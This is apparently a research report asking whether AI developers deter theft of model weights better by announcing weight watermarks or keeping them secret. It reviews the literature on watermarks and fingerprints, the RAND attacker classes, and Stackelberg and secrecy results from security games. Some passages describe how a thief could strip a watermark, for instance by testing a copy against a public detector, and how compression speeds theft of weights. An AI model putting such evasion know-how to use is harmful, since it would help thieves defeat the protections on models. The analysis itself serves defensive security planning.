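# Public or secret weight watermarks: what Stackelberg security games predict about deterring theft of frontier AI models

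## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A weight watermark is a hidden signal that a developer puts into an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so that the developer can later recognise a stolen copy. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models treat such theft as a serious threat. Anthropic's ASL-3 standards, a set of safeguards for models above certain capability thresholds, aim to protect weights from theft.

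A developer that watermarks its model's weights has to decide whether to say so. An announcement might deter thieves, but it might also warn them to look for the mark and remove it before anyone tests the copy. Game theorists have a standard model for choices like this, the Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a plan of protection and an attacker observes the plan before deciding what to do. Applied to watermarks, the model should predict whether announcing the mark deters theft better than hiding it.

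"Public or secret" is too coarse a choice for such a model, though, because a developer can make a watermark public in different ways that give a thief very different amounts of help. It can disclose only that its weights carry a mark. It can publish the marking method but withhold the secret number that determines where the mark sits. Or it can release a tool that tests any model for the mark.

### What the thief gets and what the mark does

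A model's weights are the product of expensive ingredients, which RAND (2024), the US policy research organisation, lists as computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these costs, along with the usage limits and monitoring that the developer imposes on paying customers. It still needs the architecture (the layout of the network), which it may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the copy.

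A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which gives some protection against theft, but perhaps less than developers once assumed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that an attacker willing to retrain the model a little afterwards could shrink the weights 16-fold with little loss, and possibly by far more for larger models. In their model of an attack, this cuts the time it takes to secretly copy the weights out of a data centre from months to days.

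A model can leak without a break-in. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large model to the sharing site Hugging Face. The chief executive of the French developer Mistral then confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model and that an employee of a business partner had made it public.

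Brown and colleagues give three uses for a weight watermark: identifying stolen models in the wild, working out when and where the theft happened, and pursuing legal remedies. All three come after the theft. The watermark does not encrypt the weights, slow the copying or stop the copy from running, so it can prevent a theft only if the thief foresees the consequences of the stolen model being recognized and decides not to steal it.

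### Scheme, key, detector and four levels of disclosure

A watermark has three parts that a developer can disclose separately. The *scheme* is the method of marking. The *key* is the secret that determines where the mark is and what it contains. The *detector* is the test that finds it. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the scheme spreads a 128-bit message over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the network. The key would include the list of chosen weights, and the detector reads those weights and decodes the message. The paper makes the scheme public, but its readers still don't know which weights a given developer has altered.

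Four levels of disclosure follow from this:

- **Level 0, silence.** The developer says nothing about any watermark.
- **Level 1, presence only.** The developer says that its weights carry a mark, but not how.
- **Level 2, public scheme.** The developer publishes the method and keeps the key secret.
- **Level 3, public detector.** Anyone, including the thief, can test a model for the mark.

Publishing the detector as well as the scheme helps a thief more than it might seem. A thief who knows only the scheme can try to damage the mark but has to guess whether the attempt worked. If the detector is also public, the thief can keep altering the copy and testing it until the detector no longer finds the mark.

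The levels describe what the developer discloses, which may differ from what the weights contain. A developer that discloses nothing may have marked every copy it owns. A developer that claims a mark without giving details may be bluffing, and an outsider has no direct way to check.

Detectors also differ in the access they require. Some read the weights directly, so the owner or an ally must obtain the suspect file. Others only send queries to the suspect model and check for a telltale response, so they can test a model that the thief offers online. Neither works on a copy that the thief keeps private.

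### Watermarks, fingerprints and distillation

Unlike a weight watermark, an output watermark marks the text that a model writes, for instance by slightly shifting the odds between candidate words, so that someone can later trace the text to the model. Xu and colleagues classify methods by purpose, so a signal that a developer trains into the weights still counts as a text watermark if its goal is to trace text. Many output watermarks are applied by the software that picks each word, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without that software.

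A *fingerprint* is a trait that a model acquires as a by-product of its architecture and training. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a watermark, which an owner embeds with a key and checks for with a keyed detector. To check a fingerprint, the owner measures the trait in both the suspect model and the original and compares the results. For example, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares how widely the weights are spread in different parts of the network, and reports evidence that one published model, Pangu Pro MoE, may derive from another, Qwen-2.5 14B. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the singular values of certain weight matrices (numbers that summarise how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions). Both methods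 need only the weights, with no queries to the model.

Researchers use the term "watermark" inconsistently. Xu and colleagues classify model watermarks as "invasive fingerprinting". Liu and colleagues found the same technique, in which a secret prompt triggers a prearranged reply, called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. In this report, a watermark is always something the developer put in on purpose.

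Fingerprints expose a thief to some risk of recognition even if the developer has marked nothing, so a watermark adds less to that risk than it first seems. A watermark's keyed evidence may be firmer than a fingerprint's, since Liu and colleagues describe conclusions from similarity as generally probabilistic. A watermark can also differ from copy to copy, while a fingerprint is much the same on every server that holds the model. For example, the message in the scheme of Brown and colleagues records the time and the server or data centre, which could narrow down where the leak began. However, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* argues that natural traits are much harder to erase than planted marks, because a thief can deliberately target a planted mark for removal.

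*Distillation* means training a model on another model's answers to a large number of questions, without taking its weights. On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in accusing China-based AI companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, calls the practice the core of those companies' development strategy. RAND counts distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights. That makes sense for a security team planning its defences, but it would blur the question here, because the watermark is in the weights and the imitator never copies them. Some watermarks also affect a model's behaviour and might in principle pass to an imitation, but existing ones are weak at this, according to *DeepTracer* (2025), which proposes a watermark designed to survive imitation.

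Distillation does affect deterrence in another way, because it is the thief's fallback. A thief who steals weights gains only the value of the copy beyond what distillation would have given. The size of that margin is disputed. Brown and colleagues write that distilled models typically fall well short of the original. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. If Kratsios is closer to the truth, a modest penalty could deter a thief from stealing the weights, though the developer would then face distillation instead.

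### Who the thieves are, and which of them a court can reach

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions. The last column below is an inference from those definitions and is not part of RAND's scale.

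| Class | Size of the operation | Budget | Typical actors | Can a court reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Yes, once someone identifies them |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Often, depending on the country |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months; or an insider with access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Insiders and companies usually; gangs abroad seldom |
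| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies | Hardly ever |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Hardly ever |

The definitions of OC4 and OC5 include "legal cover" among the state resources available to these attackers. The attackers most able to steal a frontier model therefore have the least to fear from lawsuits, and they are also likely to be the best at removing a watermark. Good ordinary security further limits what lawsuits can deter. RAND pairs each attacker class with a security level that should hold it off, so a developer that reaches level 3 has probably already stopped most of the thieves whom a court could punish.

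Insiders are the main exception. They already have access, and the experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that they are a significant source of risk. They can also be identified, and a court can reach their employers and assets. An insider may know whether the weights carry a watermark, whatever the company tells the public.

RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* mentions other tools that governments can use against states, including sanctions and public statements that blame a named country for an attack. These do penalize a state, but probably less severely and less reliably than a court judgment penalizes a company. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) finds that the frameworks meant to govern state conduct online, including the UN norms, often lack means of enforcement.

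### Deterrence, attribution and the chain between them

Deterrence stops a theft before anyone attempts it. In its simplest form it is a comparison, and a thief who cares only about average outcomes goes ahead when

*gain from the copy − cost of the attempt > expected penalty.*

Attribution comes after the theft and establishes whose model the copy is and, if possible, who took it. Attribution and deterrence can each occur without the other. A secret mark that works perfectly may let the owner prove theft in court but deter nobody, because the thief never knew of it. A bluff, in which the owner falsely claims that the model is watermarked, can deter theft but can't help prove it.

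Attribution involves identifying where a stolen model came from and who stole it, and a watermark is much better at the first. Recognising the mark shows which developer the model came from, and perhaps which server, but not who broke in. The company running the copy may have bought it from someone else.

For a watermark, the expected penalty depends on a chain of four links:

*expected penalty = belief × survival × exposure × penalty.*

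Belief is the thief's estimate of the probability that the weights carry a mark the owner can read. Survival is the probability that the mark is still readable after everything the thief has done to the weights. Exposure is the probability that the thief uses the copy in a way that lets the owner or an ally test it. Penalty is the thief's expected loss if the mark is found, allowing for the chance that nobody acts on the finding. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Deterrence depends on the thief's own estimates of all four quantities, while attribution depends on whether the mark actually exists, survives and can be tested for.

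Because the links are multiplied together, moderate doubt about each one sharply reduces the expected penalty. If the thief puts belief, survival and exposure at one half each, a penalty of $80 million adds only $10 million to whatever expected loss a fingerprint already creates.

Disclosure can strengthen some of these links and weaken others. Announcing a mark should raise belief. Publishing the scheme may make the announcement more credible, but it also shows the thief what kind of signal to attack, which may lower survival. A public detector also lets the thief confirm that the attack succeeded. Exposure can fall too, since a thief who takes the mark seriously has a reason to keep the copy private. That weakens the threat of recognition, but it also deprives the thief of revenue from customers.

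## What a defender gains by committing in public

A defender can gain by revealing its defence before an attacker acts, even though the attacker can use what it learns. Heinrich von Stackelberg described this effect in 1934 for two competing firms. A firm that fixes its output before its rival does can earn more, because the rival then has to adapt. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) recounts two conditions that Thomas Schelling later identified for this advantage. The first mover must be unable to take its choice back, and the rival must reliably learn what the choice was.

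### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints. The airport has more entrance roads than the police can watch. Before ARMOR, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it through a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who recorded its locations could predict the next one.

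ARMOR assigns a probability to each possible combination of checkpoints, with more weight on the roads that matter most, and then draws the schedule at random using these probabilities. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) assumes that attackers will learn the probabilities by watching. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) likewise justifies treating security as a Stackelberg game on the grounds that an attacker who can observe the defender repeatedly will learn how often it takes each action.

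An attacker who learns the probabilities still doesn't know the day's roster. After months of watching, an attacker might know that a certain road has a checkpoint on 40% of mornings, but not whether it will have one tomorrow. This is why the police could let television stations and *Newsweek* report on ARMOR, and why Taylor and colleagues can write that knowing about the system does not make it less effective.

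Most of the evidence that ARMOR works shows that it randomises well. In the model, three dog teams on an ARMOR schedule protect the terminals better than six teams that pick terminals with equal odds. In laboratory games, ARMOR's schedules also beat equal odds against human attackers, whether those attackers saw the defender's strategy perfectly or not at all. Neither result compares a public plan with a secret one. Security experts told the researchers that ARMOR's visibility helps to deter attacks, but Taylor and colleagues concede that nobody can count attacks that didn't happen.

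### Targets, coverage and the attacker's choice

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives the general model behind ARMOR. A defender has too few resources to cover all its targets, and an attacker picks one to attack. Each target has four payoffs, one to each side if the target is covered when attacked and one to each side if it isn't. The only restriction is that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so the two sides may rank the targets quite differently.

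The defender's plan is a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among possible deployments with fixed probabilities. Suppose that it covers targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 2 and 3 the other half. Target 2 then has a coverage probability of 100%, and the other two have 50% each. If *c* is the coverage probability of a target, an attack on it gives the attacker, on average,

*c × (attacker's payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (attacker's payoff if uncovered).*

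The same formula with the defender's payoffs gives the defender's average result. An attacker who knows the coverage probabilities works out their own average result for each target and attacks the target where it is highest. This choice is the attacker's *best response*. In ARMOR the attacker can also choose not to attack, which lets the model represent deterrence.

The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each plan it could adopt, then commits to the plan whose predicted result it likes most. The outcome is a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. "Strong" means that if two targets are equally attractive to the attacker, it is assumed to pick the one the defender prefers. The defender can usually make the attacker strictly prefer that target by shifting a little coverage. When Taylor and colleagues had attackers break ties at random, or in the way worst for the defender, the results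 for ARMOR's dog patrols barely changed.

The gain from commitment is how much better the defender does by committing than it would do otherwise. The usual benchmark for a defender who doesn't commit is a *Nash equilibrium* of the game in which both sides choose at the same time. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The attacker in this game doesn't see the defender's plan, but it knows the defender's options and payoffs and can reason about what a sensible defender would do.

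### One asset and one thief

In a simple example, a defender decides each day whether to inspect a single asset, and a thief decides whether to steal it. The thief gains 100 from an undetected theft and loses 300 if caught. The defender loses 10 by inspecting, plus another 50 if the inspection catches a theft. It loses 200 if a theft happens without an inspection.

| | Thief steals | Thief stays away |
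|---|---|---|
| **Defender inspects** | Defender −60, thief −300 | Defender −10, thief 0 |
| **Defender does not inspect** | Defender −200, thief +100 | Defender 0, thief 0 |

If both choose at once, neither can settle on a fixed action. A thief who was sure of an inspection would stay away. The defender would then save its 10 by not inspecting, and the thief would come back. In equilibrium both sides randomise, each with odds that leave the other indifferent. If the defender inspects with probability *p*, stealing gives the thief an average of

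*100(1 − p) − 300p = 100 − 400p,*

which is zero at *p* = 25%. If the thief steals with probability *q*, inspecting costs the defender 10 + 50*q* and not inspecting costs it 200*q*. The two are equal at *q* = 10/150, or one day in 15. The defender then loses 200/15 a day on average, about 13.3.

If the defender instead commits publicly to inspecting on 26% of days, stealing has an average payoff of 100 − 104 = −4, so the thief stays away. The defender's only cost is then inspection, which averages 2.6 a day. Inspecting on just over 25% of days is still enough to deter the thief and lowers that cost to about 2.5, compared with the 13.3 the defender was losing without commitment.

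Committing hardly changes how often the defender inspects, but the defender now inspects because it has committed to, even though the thief has stopped coming. Without commitment, a defender that expected no theft would have no reason to pay for inspections, so some theft has to continue to make them worth their cost.

The arrangement could break down because, once the thief is deterred, the defender would be 10 better off each time it skipped an inspection, and a thief who suspects this has no reason to stay away. Announcing a plan therefore isn't enough. Something has to hold the defender to its plan, such as an outside auditor or a thief who watches long enough to notice skipped inspections.

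The defender must also commit only to how often it inspects and keep the days secret. If the thief could find out each morning whether an inspection was due, it would steal on the 75% of days without one, and the defender's average loss would rise from 2.5 to 152.5.

In this game, a harsher penalty helps the defender only to the extent that the thief can count on the inspections. Suppose a caught thief loses 900 instead of 300. The inspection rate that deters theft falls from 25% to 10%, and a committed defender's cost falls from 2.5 to 1. A defender that can't commit also inspects less often, but it gains nothing. The thief still steals one day in 15, because that rate depends only on the defender's own costs, and the defender's average loss stays at 13.3.

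A defender that commits needs a reasonable estimate of the thief's gain. If an undetected theft is actually worth 150 to the thief, an inspection rate just over 25% won't deter it. The thief steals every day, and the defender loses about 165 on average. But the defender can add a safety margin with little extra loss. Inspecting on 40% of days deters any thief whose gain is below 200, and the defender loses only 4 on average. Even if it inspects every day, it loses 10, which is less than the 13.3 it loses without commitment. ARMOR handles this uncertainty by including several types of attacker with different payoffs and weighting each type by its likelihood.

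### When inspection costs almost nothing

The defender's gain from commitment is proportional to the cost of an inspection, *k*. Without commitment, the thief steals with probability *k*/150, and the defender's expected loss is 200 times that, or 4*k*/3. With commitment, the defender inspects a quarter of the time, at an expected cost of *k*/4. The gain is therefore 13*k*/12, slightly more than the cost of one inspection.

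| Cost of an inspection | Chance of theft without commitment | Average loss without commitment | Average cost with commitment | Gain from commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 in 3 | 133.3 | 25 | 108.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 15 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 1 in 150 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,500 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The gain from committing falls towards zero as the cost of inspection does. Without commitment, the inspection rate stays at 25% in every row of the table, while theft almost disappears. When inspections cost almost nothing, very little theft is enough to make them worthwhile. The thief can work this out, so it expects inspections whether or not the defender announces them.

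The argument assumes, however, that the thief knows what an inspection costs the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the defender's plan needs to know only its own payoffs, while one who can't see it must also know the defender's payoffs. They find it much harder to justify assuming the second kind of knowledge in practice. A thief who wrongly believes that inspections are expensive, or who has never heard of them, may steal from a defender that inspects every day. Telling such a thief the truth can prevent a theft even when inspecting is free. The defender then only needs to inform the thief, without committing to anything it would rather not do. A developer that can watermark its weights very cheaply may be in this position.

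### How far the result generalises

The inspection game is only one example, but part of its lesson holds very widely. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy, and whose opponent then plays a best reply, does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the same game without commitment. The same is true of the correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each side what to do. Korzhyk and colleagues give the intuition for the Nash case. The leader could always commit to its Nash strategy. The opponent would still play a best reply and, given the assumption about ties, would choose the one that suits the leader best. The leader would therefore do at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium, and would choose a different commitment only if it did better still.

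By the theorem, commitment never hurts the defender, but it may not help. It adds nothing in a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. For example, if a guard can watch only one of two equally full safes and a burglar can open only one, the guard should choose at random with equal odds. The burglar expects this anyway, and so gains nothing if the guard announces the odds.

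Deterrence works only if there is an outcome that both sides want to avoid. In the inspection game, that outcome is a caught theft, where the thief loses 300 and the defender loses 60. By committing in public, the defender steers the thief away from it, which benefits both. If the defender gained as much from catching thieves as they lost by being caught, the defender would have no reason to warn them off.

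Korzhyk and colleagues ask what a defender should do if it doesn't know whether the attacker is watching. They prove that under two conditions it need not choose between the models, because any Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. The conditions are that the attacker hits only one target, and that a patrol able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The airport checkpoints meet the second condition because each covers a single road. When a defender's resources are interchangeable and can each cover any one target, as at the airport, the best plan is also unique, apart from some borderline payoffs.

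The theorem concerns which strategy the defender should choose, but the defender's payoff can still depend on whether the attacker sees that strategy. The same is true in the inspection game, although the theorem doesn't cover it because inspections there cost money. The defender should inspect 25% of the time with or without commitment, apart from a tiny adjustment to break the tie, yet loses 13.3 without commitment and only 2.5 with it.

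Where the conditions fail, the two plans can differ greatly. US air marshals have to fly complete tours, so they can't always protect one flight without also protecting another. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker is interested only in the first two. An attack on target 2 is far worse for the defender than one on target 1. If the attacker can't see the plan, the patrol always guards the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2. If the attacker can see the plan, the defender does better by guarding the first pair only half the time. That makes target 1 just attractive enough to draw the attack, and the defender's payoff rises to 9.5.

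Another of their examples is closer to the problem of theft. An attacker can hit two of three targets, and the defender can cover only one. If target 1 is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered. For each of the other two, the defender loses 3 if it is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. A defender that can't commit leaves target 1 uncovered, because covering it saves only 1 once an attack is under way. The attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5 in total. A defender that commits in public puts two thirds of its coverage on target 1. The attacker sees this and attacks the other two instead, and the defender's loss falls to 5. Protection that does little good during an attack can still be worthwhile, but only if the attacker knows about it beforehand.

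Korzhyk and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by generating 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. When the attacker could hit only one target, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even when patrols had to cover targets in groups. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed to be one much more often.

### When the attacker cannot see the plan clearly

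The argument so far assumes that the attacker observes the plan perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argued that this assumption matters much more than economists had realised. He found that the advantage of moving first disappears entirely if the second mover sees the first mover's choice with even slight error.

A game that Huck and Müller built to test the claim shows how this happens. A leader acts either boldly or cautiously, and a follower either gives way or stands firm. The follower's best reply to boldness is to give way, which earns the leader 4.80 German marks. Its best reply to caution is to stand firm, which earns the leader 3.20. The leader would earn the most, 6.40, if it acted cautiously and the follower still gave way. If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the leader acts boldly and earns 4.80. If the two choose at the same time,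 caution pays the leader more whatever the follower does, so the leader acts cautiously, the follower stands firm, and the leader earns 3.20.

Suppose that the follower's information is right 99% of the time, and that everyone expects the leader to be bold. A follower who receives the report "cautious" will assume the report is wrong and give way. But then the leader can be cautious, knowing the follower will still give way, and get the 6.40, so it no longer makes sense to expect boldness. The only equilibrium in which both sides play fixed actions gives the leader 3.20, the same as if it had not moved first.

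van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Once players may randomise, the game also has an equilibrium close to the original Stackelberg outcome. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% error, the leader acts boldly 99% of the time. The follower gives way whenever it sees boldness, and about half the time when it sees caution. A report of caution now means something, because it is as likely to come from real caution as from an error. The leader averages 4.78 marks with 1% error and 4.60 with 10%, so it keeps most of its advantage.

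Both equilibria are mathematically sound, so theory alone doesn't settle which one people will play. Huck and Müller tried the game on 120 economics students in Berlin, with error rates of 0, 1% and 10%. With 1% error, 13 of the 20 leaders acted boldly in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% error, the number rose from 7 to 14. In an extra session of ten rounds at 10% error, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9. Followers mostly believed the report, and leaders learned to rely on that. Inexperienced players facing a lot of noise behaved roughly as Bagwell predicted, but the effect faded with experience.

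These were students playing for a few marks, and the theoretical dispute continued. In Schlag and Oechssler's (2000) model, players who learn over time often end up at the outcome without a first-mover advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that in typical games at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation still holds approximately when the noise is small. On balance, the advantage seems more robust than Bagwell suggested, at least where people can play repeatedly and learn from the results.

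The inspection game has the same weakness. If a thief is certain that the defender inspects on a quarter of days, they will attribute a week without inspections to chance, and the defender could then secretly stop inspecting. A thief who revises that belief based on what they observe gives the defender a reason to keep inspecting. Repeated observation makes it easier for the thief to notice a change. At a true rate of 25%, ten days without an inspection happen by chance about 6% of the time, and twenty such days about 0.3% of the time. A defender that makes a single hidden choice can't gain credibility through repeated observation, so it needs another way to make its claim believable.

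Observation can also fail because it takes effort or money. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small amount of either is enough, in many standard games, to leave both sides with the payoffs they would have if the leader's action were invisible. A follower who is already sure what the leader has done won't bother to check, and a leader whom nobody checks can do something else. As with noise, the result requires highly rational players, and commitment regains its value in models where players make some mistakes. The result still gives a defender a reason to make its commitment easy and inexpensive to verify.

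Korzhyk and colleagues also consider a defender that can only assign a probability to the attacker seeing its plan. If one of the defender's Stackelberg strategies is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium choice whatever the probability. Otherwise the best plan may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy, and the defender has to estimate how likely the attacker is to see the plan.

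## When a defender does better by hiding part of its defence

The theorem that public commitment never hurts a defender assumes that the attacker knows what resources the defender has, even if it can't see how the defender uses them. A defender that knows something about its own strength that the attacker doesn't can sometimes gain more from hiding it than from committing in public. This may be why police forces use plain-clothes officers and unmarked cars.

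*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) compares commitment with *strategic secrecy*. Under strategic secrecy, the defender hides part of its defences from an attacker who knows that it may be hiding something.

### A police station with one or two patrol units

In their example, a police station guards three districts, A, B and C. It has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the other half. The attacker knows these odds and chooses one district to attack.

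| | No patrol in the district | Patrol in the district |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on A or B** | Attacker +12, station −12 | 0 for both |
| **Attack on C** | Attacker +2, station −2 | 0 for both |

Suppose first that the station reveals how many units it has and the attacker also learns how often each district has a patrol. A station with one unit should split its time equally between A and B. An attack on either then gives the attacker 6 on average and the station −6. C needs no patrol because it is worth only 2.

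A station with two units could keep one in A and one in B, but the attacker would see this and take the 2 in C. The station does better to cover A and B 7/8 of the time each and C 1/4 of the time. An attack then yields 1.5 on average, whether in A or B (12 × 1/8) or in C (2 × 3/4), and the station's result is −1.5.

Suppose the station disguises its second unit, so the attacker sees one unit every day. On one-unit days the station still splits its time between A and B. On two-unit days it covers both completely and leaves C empty. Across all days, A and B each have a patrol 75% of the time, so attacking one of them is worth 12 × 1/4 = 3 on average. This is still more than the 2 from attacking C, so the attacker keeps choosing between A and B with equal odds. The one-unit station still gets −6, but the two-unit station now gets 0 instead of −1.5.

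The disguise works because the one-unit days keep the attacker interested in A and B. If more than two thirds of days were two-unit days, an attack on A or B would be worth less than 2. The attacker would then switch to C, and the station could no longer leave C empty.

The disguise makes attacks fail but doesn't deter them. The attacker in this example has to attack somewhere and loses nothing by meeting a patrol. Suppose instead that it could choose not to attack, and that it would lose slightly more than 3 if it met a patrol. Two visible units could then make every attack unprofitable by covering A and B 80% of the time each and C 40% of the time. The station would get 0, as it does with the disguise, but there would be no attacks. This difference matters for watermarks because they can deter a theft but can't make it fail.

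### When secrecy wins and when commitment wins

Guo and colleagues then change one payoff, so that the station gains 8 if a patrol meets the attacker in C. The attacker's payoffs are the same as before, so two visible units still make it indifferent between the districts. By the usual assumption about ties, it picks the one the station prefers, which is now C. The station's average result is

*8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5.*

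The disguise still gives 0, because it draws the attacker to A and B, away from the district where the station would most like to meet it. Commitment is therefore better here. The two approaches would tie at a reward of 6, and the disguise is better at any lower reward.

The original game is zero-sum, and Guo and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game of this kind, secrecy serves every type of defender at least as well as commitment. An attacker who knows that a station has two units picks the most damaging reply to the plan it announces, so an attacker who is unsure of the number can do no more damage against the same plan and may do less. The station can therefore follow that plan in secret without losing anything, and it may find a better one. Giving up commitment doesn't hurt the station either, because commitment has no value in a zero-sum game.

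Their theorem for the opposite case applies when the defender's possible strengths are so similar that it would protect the same group of valuable targets with any of them. There is an equilibrium in which the attacker behaves the same way however many units it sees. Each type of defender gets what it would get if both sides moved at once, which is never more than commitment would give it. This is true for any payoffs, and the advantage of commitment can grow large as the game moves away from zero-sum. The theorem shows that hiding a fact is useless if knowing it wouldn't change what the attacker does, though it doesn't rule out other equilibria in which secrecy does better.

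To find where the advantage shifts, Guo and colleagues generated random games with 20 targets and one to eight defender units. They set the defender's payoffs by blending the exact opposite of the attacker's payoffs with random numbers. Secrecy gave the better average result only when the opposite of the attacker's payoffs made up more than about 93% of the blend. They argue that most security problems are close to zero-sum, which would explain why real forces keep secrets. But the 93% depends on how they drew the random numbers, so it isn't a threshold for real cases, and weight theft may be further from zero-sum than the problems they describe.

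The results also depend on what the attacker believes. The attacker knows the odds of each strength and updates them by Bayes' rule after seeing how many units the station shows, taking into account how often a strong station would use a disguise. If the attacker sees a number that no station would show in equilibrium, it assumes that the station has only those units. Guo and colleagues call this the "optimistic conjecture", because a weaker station is better for the attacker.

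They also assume that a station can't show more units than it has. That holds for visible patrol cars, but a developer can claim to have a watermark when it doesn't. The model therefore fits a developer that hides a real watermark better than one that merely announces a watermark.

### Truth, secrecy and deception

In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) let the defender disclose its defence truthfully, say nothing about it, or lie about it. They summarise earlier work in which Zhuang and Bier found that, in a single round of this game, the defender should tell the truth if the attacker already knows everything about the defender except its choice of defence, and if telling the truth costs no more than hiding or lying.

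The result can reverse when the defender has private information, such as how much the target is worth or what it costs to protect. Some defenders then gain by hiding or lying, because they can pass for a less attractive target. The model doesn't have a general solution, so Zhuang and colleagues show this with numerical examples.

Their own model repeats the game over several periods. In each one, the defender chooses between short-term protection, such as police patrols, and lasting investment, and then sends its signal. The attacker decides whether to attack and learns from the outcome. If it also discovers the actual defence before the next period, it compares that with the signal and works out what kind of defender it faces, so secrecy or deception can help for only one period. If past defences stay hidden, the defender can keep up the pretence for longer. By the same logic, a developer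 that used its secret watermark as evidence in court would reveal to later thieves that it marks its models.

### When the defender misjudges the attacker

In those models the defender has the secret, but often the attacker has one instead, because the defender can only guess how much the attacker wants each target. *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System* (Nikoofal and Zhuang, 2015) compares a government that discloses its defences before a terrorist chooses a target with one that keeps them secret. Disclosure gives the government a considerable first-mover advantage only if the two sides value the targets similarly, and the advantage disappears when their valuations differ greatly.

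Nikoofal and Zhuang trace this to two errors. If the terrorist values the targets much more than the government believes, the government may spend too much on the most valuable ones. If the terrorist values them much less, the government may leave the lesser targets undefended and suffer more damage there. With secrecy, every target gets some protection in equilibrium, so the defence depends less on a correct estimate, a property they call robustness.

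In *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), by contrast, the defender prefers a public allocation even though it doesn't know the attacker's preferences either. This is probably because Bier's defender knows it is unsure and can allow for a range of attackers when it commits, whereas the government in Nikoofal and Zhuang's model suffers when its estimate is far off. In the inspection game, too, a safety margin against underestimating the thief's gain reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. Where that is the case, a poor estimate is a weak reason for secrecy.

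Nikoofal and Zhuang's result does not contradict Guo and colleagues' finding that secrecy is best when the two sides' payoffs mirror each other, because the defender faces a different problem in each model. In the police example, both sides know all the payoffs, and the more exactly their interests conflict, the less the defender can gain by steering the attacker. In Nikoofal and Zhuang's model, the defender has to predict what the attacker will do before it can steer the attacker's choice, and similar valuations make that prediction easier.

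### Revealing selected facts about the day's defence

A defender can also announce its overall plan and then reveal just enough about the day's deployment to deter an attacker. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, by Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, applies this approach to air marshals. Suppose nine marshals protect 20 identical flights, so each flight has a 45% chance of carrying one. An attacker gains 1 by attacking an unprotected flight and loses 1 by attacking a protected one. The defender loses 2 if an attack succeeds and gains 1 if a marshal stops it. Attacking gains the attacker 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 on average, so it attacks, and the defender averages −0.65.

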